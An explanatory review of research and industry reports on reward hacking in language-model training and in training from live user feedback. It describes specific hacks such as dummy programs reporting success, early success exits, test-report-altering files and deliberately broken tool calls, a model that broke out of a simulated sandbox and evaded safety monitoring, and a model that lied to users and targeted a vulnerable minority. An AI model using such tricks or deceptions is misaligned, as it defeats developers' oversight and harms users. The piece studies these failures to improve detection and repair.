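Models can still learn to hack when their training environments are varied. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on a diverse set of coding environments that needed more than a handful of different hacks. Both models learnt to hack through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers had designed one environment so that no single trick would work on every task, but both models found one that did. GPT-OSS replaced the system's command-line program with a dummy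 that always reported success.

Yudelson and Ivanov aided the process by adjusting the mix of environments during training to encourage exploration. Even so, Kimi never found a hack in one of the environments. It started with a lower tendency to hack, and the researchers had more trouble finding good training settings for it.

EleutherAI's failure may also be due to its runs being too short. Under the growth laws, a rare hack can stay close to its starting rate for most of a run, so a flat curve may mean either that the hack will never spread or that the run ended too soon, and the published results don't show which.

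In a later project, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on examples of exploits instead of using reinforcement learning, partly because fine-tuning was more predictable and allowed many more experiments. The speed at which exploits increased under fine-tuning is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, but the team also read the model's reasoning as its exploit rate rose. When the rate was about 0.5%, 62.5% of the exploits had reasoning that didn't include words such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". When the rate was 6.6%, only 17% did. The earliest exploits looked accidental, so a monitor that searches for stated intent could miss most of them when a warning would be most useful.

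### Repeating a hack from memory

The takeovers described so far all involved changes to the model's weights. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested models whose weights stayed fixed but that could remember what they had done. The models played ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing puzzle, with the earlier games still in their context. They could also browse a set of files, one of which contained the answer, and opening that file counted as a hack.

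GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 of these series. A model often played several games before it first opened the file, but once it had, it almost always hacked again in later games. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 never hacked in this set-up.

A simpler explanation for the behaviour Roth and colleagues call "addictive" is that the hard part of the hack is finding the file, and after the first time its location is in the model's context. Some series may also have been more prone to hacking from the start, which would make repeats more common even if the first hack had no influence. The game's instructions did not forbid reading other files, so some models may have treated it as allowed.

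Whatever the cause, one success could be enough for a model to adopt a hack, whereas hacks needed hundreds of rewards in Lyu and colleagues' training runs. An assistant that keeps notes between sessions could therefore adopt a hack within hours, without any change to its weights.

### What carries over to live use

These experiments measure time in updates, but it is unclear whether updates or rollouts are the better unit for predicting what a deployed model will do.

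| Experiment | Threshold | Updates | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Engels and Nanda | Successful hacks outnumber correct answers | 80–100 | 20,500–25,600 |
| Wu and Tang | Successful hacking begins to dominate | About 25 | About 6,400 |
| Prime Intellect, "copper" | Half of responses | 45 | About 5,800 |
| Prime Intellect, "Tuesday" | Half of responses | Over 100 | Over 12,800 |

A service with a million requests a day would collect 25,600 rollouts in 37 minutes. But if it used the whole day's data for one update, the weights would not move as far as they did in 100 small updates. Lyu and colleagues found that onset follows a certain number of rewards, but every update in their experiment used 256 rollouts, so the finding doesn't show how larger updates would affect onset. Deng and colleagues found that using more rollouts per problem led to onset after fewer updates, but they tested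 no more than 1,024 rollouts per update.

Most of the models were also small, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A stronger model may discover hacks that a small one would never try, but it also solves more problems honestly, which slowed hacking in several of these experiments. Greater capability could therefore speed up or slow down hacking overall, and the effect may differ between a user's routine requests and the hardest ones.

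The loopholes were unusually easy to learn. Researchers chose or built most of them for study, and in the fastest experiments the same trick worked on every task. Wong, Engels and Nanda also chose problems hard enough to produce hacking within a reasonable number of updates, so their figure of 80 to 100 updates comes from a setting selected partly for its speed. In a deployed coding assistant, a loophole might exist only in certain customers' projects, and the model would have fewer chances to practise it.

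Rewards in the coding experiments were also free of noise, since a fake test function that worked earned full marks every time. Noisier rewards from users should slow the spread of a hack. The hack would also be harder to recognise in live use, because there is no hidden set of correct tests to check the answers against.

Finally, in most of these runs, the model made many attempts at the same problem and often saw it again later. An online system with only one attempt per request has to estimate another way whether a response did better than expected. None of these experiments measured how that affects when hacking starts.

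Most of these differences suggest that a hack would need more updates to take over in live use than in the laboratory, but a deployed model may also train for much longer. Lyu and colleagues stopped after 300 updates, and the longest runs in Deng and colleagues' collection lasted 400. At one update every five hours, a model would pass 400 updates in less than three months, so a hack too slow to appear in any of these experiments could still take over within a year.

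## What else a model learns when a hack is rewarded

When training rewards a hack, the model may use the same hack on new tasks, find new hacks, or start to misbehave in ways unrelated to the original task. Each of these makes a late correction harder. If only the original hack has spread, developers know what to search for, and they can close the loophole and restore an earlier checkpoint. If the model has also learnt new hacks, closing one loophole leaves it exploiting others, so developers have to recheck the rest of their tasks and graders. If its conduct has worsened more broadly, they have to test behaviour with no obvious connection to the hack, and find out what the model did for users in the meantime.

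### From one hack to others

Hacks readily carry over to new tasks of the same kind, as Qwen3-4B's fake test functions did. Claude Mythos Preview's stray notes to "the reviewer" spread in a similar way. Anthropic says the model learned to write them in environments whose prompts did mention a reviewer.

Giving a model good values beforehand does not seem to prevent this. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compared GPT-OSS-20b with versions that had gone through character training, which teaches a model a set of rules or values. All of them then trained on some of Yudelson and Ivanov's hackable coding environments. Character training did not prevent hacking in the final evaluation, where the programming tasks had tests that contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating.

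Training on the same group of environments had already made GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 hack frequently, and these larger models sometimes found hacks they had not practised. In one unfamiliar environment, the model mostly did long calculations before the timer started and reused the results during the timed run. The researchers had expected it to use more processors than it was allowed. In other environments, the models often tried a single exploit and then stopped. They seem to have learnt a collection of tricks more than a general habit of searching for loopholes.

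Hacking can also spread between very different tasks. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), researchers trained a model to cheat on code, and its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although it wasn't rewarded for sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of cheating on code from 4.2% to 28.3%. The researchers trained this model specifically to find exploits, so hacking would probably spread less in an ordinary training run.

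Their detectors carried over to other kinds of tasks less well than the hacks did. Detectors built for code and used on another kind of task, or the reverse, scored only 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. A monitor built to catch a known hack could therefore miss the other hacks a model learns from it.

### From hacking to other misconduct

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code lied and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

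In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking can have the same effect. They used coding environments from the company's real training runs. Claude reportedly seldom found the hacks on its own, so the researchers either described them in the prompt or first trained the model on synthetic documents that discussed them. One hack ended the test program early with a success code, another returned an object that counted as equal to anything, and a third added a configuration file that made failed tests show up as passed. After learning to hack, the models also did badly in tests for sabotage, cooperation with malicious people and pretending to share their developers' aims.

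The researchers then tried ordinary safety training, which rewards good behaviour in chat-like conversations. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this removed the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent. Safety training on more varied tasks worked better, as did preventing the hacking. A developer who finds a hack late may prefer more training to discarding weeks of updates. If that training consists only of conversations, the model could pass a conversational test and still misbehave when it edits code or runs commands.

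Other models have reacted less strongly. Researchers who repeated the experiment with open models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families produced hacking easily, but misalignment was inconsistent. In the worst case, a model misbehaved in about 15% of test cases on average, mostly in a single test about framing a colleague. GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, which had learnt to hack without any documents or hints, showed essentially no new misalignment in MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests.

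The documents may explain part of the difference. They might teach a model to treat "reward hacking" as a single trait that goes with malice, so that learning to hack also strengthens the malice. In the Olmo and GPT-OSS experiment, the documents raised misalignment in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning, but MacDiarmid and colleagues saw no such rise in their model.

### Training on 80 hackable environments

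In August 2026, Anthropic reported on its largest experiment of this kind, in which it trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 real environments. For each environment, either a model had hacked it in at least one earlier training run or a quality review had found it hackable. Anthropic wanted to see what a model might become without the company's usual efforts to find and fix such environments.

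The researchers tested the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, in simulated security exercises in which another language model wrote the output of every tool. Hacker-Opus broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked systems it was not authorised to touch, including some belonging to third parties. In other tests, it tampered with its own reward, gave dangerous advice to satisfy a grader and tried to evade safety monitoring so that it could cheat.

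The checkpoint this training started from never carried out an unauthorised attack in the same simulations. Several of Anthropic's public models also misbehaved less than Hacker-Opus, but they differ from it in many other ways, so the starting checkpoint is the better comparison. Even that comparison cannot by itself separate the effects of hacking from those of further reinforcement learning.

Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or where misconduct would not earn a high reward. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond its current task. Its misconduct is therefore narrower than the general malice of some models trained on insecure code, but also easier to miss, because many ordinary alignment tests have no visible score. Reviewers of a model that keeps learning would need to include tests in which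 cheating would clearly earn a high reward.

Hacker-Opus also had far more opportunity to practise hacking than a deployed assistant with one loophole would, because all 80 of its environments were known to be hackable. The experiment is good evidence that rewarded hacking can lead a large model to serious misconduct, but it does not estimate how much misconduct one loophole would cause in a deployed assistant.

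The link to real incidents is also uncertain. Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to several cases in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during security tests. In a later assessment of these incidents, Anthropic investigated why one model, Claude Mythos 5, kept dismissing evidence that it was on the real internet, and found no single root cause. Similar biased reasoning appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding it. Adding more environments designed to teach good conduct reduced it.

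### Telling the model that the hack is allowed

If hacking leads to other misconduct because models associate cheating with bad character, removing that association should limit the other misconduct. Inoculation prompting tries to do this by telling the model during training that the hack is permitted, or even asking for it, so the model can hack without disobeying anyone. Developers remove the instruction before release.

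In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on code that passed only the supplied tests, and changed the prompts to request that kind of code. The models learned less of the unwanted behaviour and kept most of the intended skills. Instructions that produced more of the behaviour before training also gave better protection against learning it. Tan and colleagues (2025), in a paper with the same main title, found that adding one system prompt was enough to reduce unwanted side effects of fine-tuning.

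In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, inoculation cut misalignment by 75 to 90%, though the model still learnt to hack. Anthropic has since started using the method to train Claude.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by exiting early or hard-coding the answers. Training on the documents did not prevent emergent misalignment.

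Inoculation would be hard to use in online learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues used the same prompt when their model produced rollouts and when it was trained on them. A developer would not want to tell a live assistant that cheating is acceptable, so the developer could add that permission only afterwards, to the recorded data. MacDiarmid and colleagues tried a version of this by rewriting finished episodes to include a permissive prompt and fine-tuning a model on them, but misalignment still appeared, especially in agentic tests.

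A related method called recontextualization may suit live data better. Azarbal and colleagues collected answers under prompts that discouraged misbehaviour, then trained on them as if the prompts had allowed it. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this teaches models to resist misbehaviour even when they have permission. Developers could give a live assistant the discouraging prompt without harming users, though any hack that happened anyway would still be in the data.

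### Misconduct that appears only on cue

A model can also look repaired when its misconduct has only become harder to trigger, which Dubiński and colleagues call conditional misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT models on insecure code, applied one of several remedies and asked eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. They then repeated the questions with a cue that resembled the training data.

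| Remedy | Model | Misaligned answers without the cue | Cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing 20% insecure code with 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | Answer as a Python string | 22.3% |
| Training on 10,000 ordinary chats afterwards | GPT-4o | Near zero | Answer as a Python string | 0.41% |
| Having users request insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | Material for a class | 7.1% |

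The mixed data most resembles a live loophole, because it contains a few bad examples among mostly ordinary work. Models trained on a mix with only 5% insecure code still gave misaligned answers when the cue was present, so a small share of hacks might cause misalignment that a standard test would miss. The analogy is loose, because another model wrote the insecure code, whereas an assistant learning from live use trains on its own work. Training on ordinary chats afterwards left much less misalignment than mixing did, but the model still gave misaligned answers about ten times as often with the cue as without it.

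An inoculation prompt can itself become a cue for the behavior it was meant to prevent. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with a system prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Seven of the ten trained models identified as Hitler in at most 1% of answers without a system prompt, but restoring the training prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. Some models also took on the persona when the prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only prompts very close to it brought the persona back.

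The effect was weaker in set-ups closer to reinforcement learning. When GPT-4.1 trained on false trivia answers it had written itself, the inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. Prompts with a similar or opposite meaning produced no misaligned answers. With DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. These differences may help explain why inoculation worked so well for Anthropic. However, Dubiński and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, and not every model benefited from training on its own answers.

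Reviewers cannot test every prompt that might bring back suppressed behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the behaviour returned most strongly with prompts that produced internal activations similar to the inoculation prompt's, and that this similarity predicted its return better than the wording did. Developers could use this similarity to choose which prompts to test. It would be less useful for a hack that nobody had noticed, because they would not know which context to compare with.

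Other proposals would make the triggers narrower. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) leaves the inoculation prompt off a small set of clean examples and trains on them in varied contexts, so that the model learns to behave well in each context. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) uses small sets of added weights, instead of a prompt, to produce the unwanted behaviour during training. Both methods require developers to know which behaviour they want to suppress.

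### From one agent to another

A hack can also spread to models that no one has trained on it. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) first taught small open models to hack, using synthetic documents and then 500 reinforcement learning updates. They then showed the models' code to 14 other models as examples of a teammate's work. The examples came from different tasks and had all passed a flawed test program. The researchers counted a new submission as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the flawed tests and failed a stricter check.

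Some of the strongest models copied the hacks most often. These are the rates for a selection of them after seeing five examples:

| Model shown the examples | Hacks after seeing altered test reports | Hacks after seeing early exits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7% | 0.0% |
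| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The file that altered test reports spread more than the bare exit command, probably because it looked like ordinary test infrastructure, while the exit command has no obvious connection with solving the task. GPT-5.5 sometimes had a low hacking rate on its first attempt but hacked later. When the first attempt failed and it saw the error messages, it hacked in up to 29.5% of cases, depending on whose code it had been shown. Hacks also passed from planners to coders through written plans, without any example code.

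Hu and colleagues then removed the original hacker and passed each agent's successful submissions to the next. Suppose each agent sees k examples. Let θ be its chance of hacking when exactly one of them is a hack, and u its chance of solving the task honestly when none is. While hacks are rare, each step multiplies their share of the passing submissions by about

R = kθ/u.

The hack spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. With five examples and an honest success rate of 50%, it spreads if one bad example leads to a hack more than 10% of the time. At a success rate of 90%, the threshold is 18%. Honest solutions dilute the hacks here much as they compete with hacks in training. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks, but on hard tasks several chains kept hacking after the source was gone. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, early exits became more common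 along the chain, and the comments justifying them became more frequent and more persuasive.

These experiments covered only Python tasks and three known tricks, and the first agent in each chain had been trained with a method designed to produce hacks. The weights of the agents that copied it stayed fixed, so the hack lasted only as long as the code, plan or shared memory remained in their context. If those agents were also learning online, a copied hack that passed its tests would earn a reward, and training could then reinforce it in their weights too, but Hu and colleagues did not test this.

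Their results suggest a problem for rollback. Restoring an old checkpoint removes a hack from the weights but leaves the hacked code in customers' repositories and shared memories, where the restored model could find it and copy it again. Developers would have to clean up those files as well, or at least keep them out of the model's context until someone had checked them.

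## Deployed models trained on users' reactions

Without a hidden set of correct tests, a developer that trains on live use has to build the reward from what users do, such as accepting an edit, undoing it or complaining about it. Cursor has published accounts of doing this with two models, and describes two reward hacks in one of those accounts.

### From a keypress to a reward

Cursor Tab, the company's code-completion model, has the simpler reward. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, predicting the user's next edit, which the user can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the principle with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

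0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore earns the most reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours.

Cursor wanted the model to make fewer suggestions, and it made 21% fewer. The acceptance rate rose by 28%, so users accepted only about 1% more suggestions for the same number of requests. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

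Even such a simple reward requires some guessing about what users mean. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open-source recipe for training a completion model in the same way, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A good suggestion is therefore recorded as a rejection if the user spends 11 seconds reading it.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

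Composer is an agent that edits files, runs commands and talks with the user, so its developers have many more reactions to interpret. It learns most of its skills before any live training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. Live training then refines a model that is already good enough for people to use.

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues detailed the five-hour live cycle. Software in the editor records how users react to the current checkpoint, and feedback on an edit usually arrives within an hour. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from these interactions, converts the reactions into rewards and updates all the model's weights. The automated tests before release include CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor's own engineering work.

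In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, Cursor's infrastructure partner, explained that each request produces only one rollout, whereas a simulated task might produce 16 or 128. Cursor therefore can't use GRPO's group comparisons, and it needs large batches to get a usable signal from the noise.

In the same interview, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, said that live training has to take "very large steps". He may have meant that each update uses a lot of data, or that it changes the weights a lot. If the weights change a lot, a hack could take over in fewer updates than the 80 to 100 it took in the Leetcode experiment. Cassano also declined to describe the reward signal, so outsiders can't look for loopholes in it.

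Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

These are modest improvements on things users care about. Cursor gives no sample size or margin of error, and the measures could also reward evasion. A model that avoided difficult edits would make only easy ones, which users are more likely to keep, and asking a question usually takes it less time than writing code. Two of the three measures might therefore improve while the model became less useful.

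### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer calls tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call. In one of its reward hacks, Composer learnt to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those examples were discarded instead of earning a negative reward.

Discarded examples can't reinforce anything, so the habit probably spread through the penalties on other responses. In the plain policy gradient, penalising one response makes the alternatives more likely. On tasks where most real attempts fail, the penalties shift probability away from real attempts and partly towards broken calls, which are never penalised. Lyu and colleagues' measure of exposure counts rewarded hacks, so it would have stayed at zero throughout. Anyone who reviewed only the examples used for training would also have found no broken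 calls, while the average reward might have risen as likely failures dropped out.

The repair was to keep broken calls in the data as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't say what revealed the problem.

The other hack exploited the reward function. Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learnt to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. This was hard to distinguish from good behaviour because Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous.

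Tab's simplified reward limits how often the model avoids making suggestions, because a suggestion with more than a 25% chance of acceptance earns more than staying silent. With Composer's reward, the incentive to hold back from editing never reversed, because of what Cursor calls a quirk in the function, and editing rates would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened.

Cursor doesn't explain the quirk, but a simple reward can have the same property. Suppose the training program scores each edit relative to the average edit and gives every question a zero. Edits below the average then score lower than questions, so the model stops making them. That raises the average, which leaves other edits below it, and the process continues until the model makes hardly any edits.

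Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate. It published a chart of that rate but not how long it took to detect either hack. It also hasn't said how many checkpoints contained the hacks, how many users they affected or whether it restored earlier weights. If a hack went unnoticed for a week, it could have passed through more than 30 checkpoints. Cursor's account is good evidence that hacks arise in live training and that developers can fix them, but it doesn't show how long developers have to do so.

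### Can users catch the hacks?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training, because the model can exploit any part of the system that collects data and turns it into rewards. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with, because real users have work to finish and will object, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. Each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" that Cursor can use to improve training.

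They add that if the reward accurately reflects what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but a reward hack is possible only where it doesn't. The argument therefore holds only if users' objections reach the developers by some route other than the faulty reward.

Users' reactions would probably expose obvious failures. If an assistant keeps breaking its own tool calls, users will see their tasks stall, and some will complain or switch to another model. But users have little reason to report a clarifying question, because any single question looks reasonable. The problem was how often Composer asked questions across all its users, which only Cursor could see.

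Cursor has also caught hacks in simulated training, where there were no users to complain. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache and decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor found these workarounds with AI-based monitoring tools. A simulation can therefore have checks beyond its own score, and live training needs similar checks for faults that users don't notice.

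Timing also limits what users can report. If an assistant disables a test and lets a bug through, the user may discover the bug weeks after accepting the edit. By then the acceptance has already counted as a reward, and the user may not connect the bug with the assistant. Some feedback is also dishonest. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack in which users who can only rate a model's answers plant information that the model then gives to all users.

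### When users like the fault

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update's training used people's reactions, although it was a batch release rather than online learning. OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of what went wrong.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

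OpenAI's automated evaluations mostly looked good before release, and the small group of users in its A/B test liked the model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no release test for it. It decided to release the model based on the good results, despite the testers' impressions.

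The correction took less than a week:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began the release, which it completed the next day.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI therefore discovered the behaviour about three days after the release began. The full detection lag was longer because training had reinforced the behaviour before release, but OpenAI doesn't say when that reinforcement started. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

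This case partly supports Cursor's argument, since user feedback helped expose the problem. But users in the A/B test had also favoured the update. OpenAI says it gave too much weight to short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone may enjoy a flattering reply but come to dislike an assistant that flatters them every day.

Online learning could make this kind of fault harder to notice. GPT-4o changed all at once, so testers and users could easily compare it with the previous version. If a model became slightly more agreeable with each update, every checkpoint might look like a small improvement on the one before. A five-hour cycle would also have produced about 14 more checkpoints in the three days before OpenAI recognised the problem.

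### A fault that affects 2% of users

Sycophancy affected enough people that their complaints were hard to miss. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when only a few users reward bad behaviour. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on ratings from users simulated by language models. In each round, the model held conversations with these users, and the researchers then trained it to favour the highly rated conversations over the poorly rated ones. They used the updated model in the next round.

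At first, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win a good rating. The original safety-trained model almost never behaved harmfully in most settings, but it learnt to do so within a few rounds. In one setting, it tried to book a ticket for the user and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and gave poor ratings when the model reported it, so the model learnt to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

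The researchers then made only some users gameable in a setting that resembled therapy. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learnt to recognise them from their background information and encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use, while treating everyone else appropriately. The effect persisted when the background information no longer described the gameable users as gullible.

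A model that misbehaves with every user in a 2% minority misbehaves in only about 2% of conversations. An alarm set at 10% would never go off, and the hack would never reach Deng and colleagues' threshold for onset, which is one half. Average satisfaction would rise because the affected users gave good ratings. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Reading the model's reasoning would not necessarily have helped detect the problem either, since the model almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

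Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Removing conversations that another language model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the false confirmations, but the model learnt to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

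Williams and colleagues argue only that a small minority of users might plausibly give ratings like their simulated ones, not that users in general would. They saw similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small. The experiment shows that a model can learn to target a minority, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. For a coding assistant, the vulnerable minority might be customers who accept edits without reading them, and they would be unlikely to file bug reports.

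### Evidence from Meta's users

Meta has since tested similar signals on real people. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of them, also as batch updates, about once a month between August 2024 and April 2025. It compared each with its predecessor in a seven-day A/B test.

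The researchers trained models to predict users' reactions, such as whether someone would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. They concluded that these predictions were too easy to exploit to be used directly as rewards for reinforcement learning. Users often rated the final answer but not an early clarifying question, so the predicted ratings favoured long answers over questions. Composer's reward had the opposite bias, so whether a model learns to ask too many questions or too few depends on how the developer assigns credit for a reaction. Thumbs-ups were also common at the end of a conversation, when people exchange pleasantries, which favoured flattery.

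Meta instead used preferences from trained annotators as its main reward, but this also went wrong. Version 12 beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time on the reward score based on user conversations, well above the usual 50 to 65%, but only 43.7% of the time on the score based on internal conversations. In the A/B test, Meta's measure of how deeply users engaged fell by 2.9%. The model had also begun to overuse emojis. Engagement recovered over the next three versions. Meta now treats a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two scores, as a warning.

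This is some of the best evidence for Cursor's view, because real users' behaviour exposed a fault that had registered as a large improvement on one of the reward scores. This was possible because Meta measured engagement separately from the reward. A developer that uses its best measures of user behaviour as rewards loses that independent check unless it keeps some of them out of training. Engagement can also miss some faults, such as flattery, which might keep people talking.

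The emojis were also difficult to remove. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so using them could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 updates. The researchers attribute this to the model imitating the style of earlier messages in each conversation. A model may therefore keep a habit after developers fix the reward, because its old replies remain in users' conversations.

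### Other systems that learn from live use

Most developers still use users' reactions to plan the next training run. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* describes giving an unfinished coding model to a small group of users and collecting their feedback while training continued. Cursor also uses feedback, along with A/B tests, to help choose the tasks for its next large run, according to a talk published by AI Engineer (2026).

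Research systems come closer to Composer's live cycle. Fallah and colleagues' system sits behind an ordinary chat interface, stores rollouts from agents in use, and trains on them in the background, so a company could add weight updates without rebuilding its agent. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* trains only on records of past interactions, because the developer's servers usually can't access the user's computer.

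### How quickly a repair takes effect

Once Cursor understands a fault, it can correct the reward and release a retrained checkpoint about five hours later. At Meta's pace, users would have waited about a month for the next version. OpenAI restored an old version, but even that took a day.

After developers correct the reward, most of the improvement in the model may come quickly, but the rest can take much longer. Suppose a hack follows the plain growth law, takes 100 updates to climb from 0.1% to 50% of responses, and then faces a penalty as large as its former advantage. Its decline would mirror its climb, falling below 10% after one or two updates and below 1% after about 11, or just over two days at Cursor's pace. Getting back to 0.1% would take another 89 updates, or more than 18 days. If the loophole reopened before then, the hack would start from a higher rate than it did the first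 time.

But a shorter cycle gets the hack to users sooner if no one has noticed it. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Cursor is trying to shorten the cycle for now but will have to lengthen it as agents take on longer tasks. Users would then judge finished work instead of single edits, so their feedback should be more informative, but there would be less of it.

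## How long developers have taken to find and repair flawed training

Cursor has not published how long Composer's two hacks went unnoticed. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some dates for faults in models they train in batches, which gives staff time to check each model before release. Most of these dates come from Anthropic's post of 31 August 2026 and three OpenAI posts published between April and August 2026.

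| Fault | How developers noticed | Time until they noticed | Repair | Time the repair took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to hack its rewards | Not published | Until late in training | Not published | Not published |
| Claude Mythos Preview wrote notes to an imagined reviewer and piled on caveats | Staff saw the notes and caveats | Probably three days or less | Rollback and changed environments | Not published; cost three days of training |
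| Reward functions could see Claude's private reasoning | Not published | Long enough to affect three models | Rebuilt the training software | About a month, but later models also had leaks |
| More than 10% of Anthropic's environments had loopholes or other defects | Review during a freeze | Not published | Fixed and recertified each environment | About a month |
| OpenAI's models overused words such as "goblin" | Complaints from users, then a word count | Unknown | Removed a reward and filtered training data | More than four months, and the next model still had the habit |
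| OpenAI's models misused an internal system | An outage | Just under eight weeks | Rebuilt the system | Three days, but the misuse resumed at once |

The times range from days to months, even though all of these developers could have paused training to investigate. The time for Mythos Preview is the shortest and best documented. Anthropic went back three days to a checkpoint that did not yet show the behaviour, so staff must have acted within about three days of the behaviour becoming visible. Training may have begun to reinforce it earlier, while the notes were still too rare to notice.

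### Seeing a fault without looking into it

OpenAI measured the goblin habit months before it understood the cause. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar with them, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to count those too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look especially alarming, and OpenAI searched for the cause only after GPT-5.4 used the words even more.

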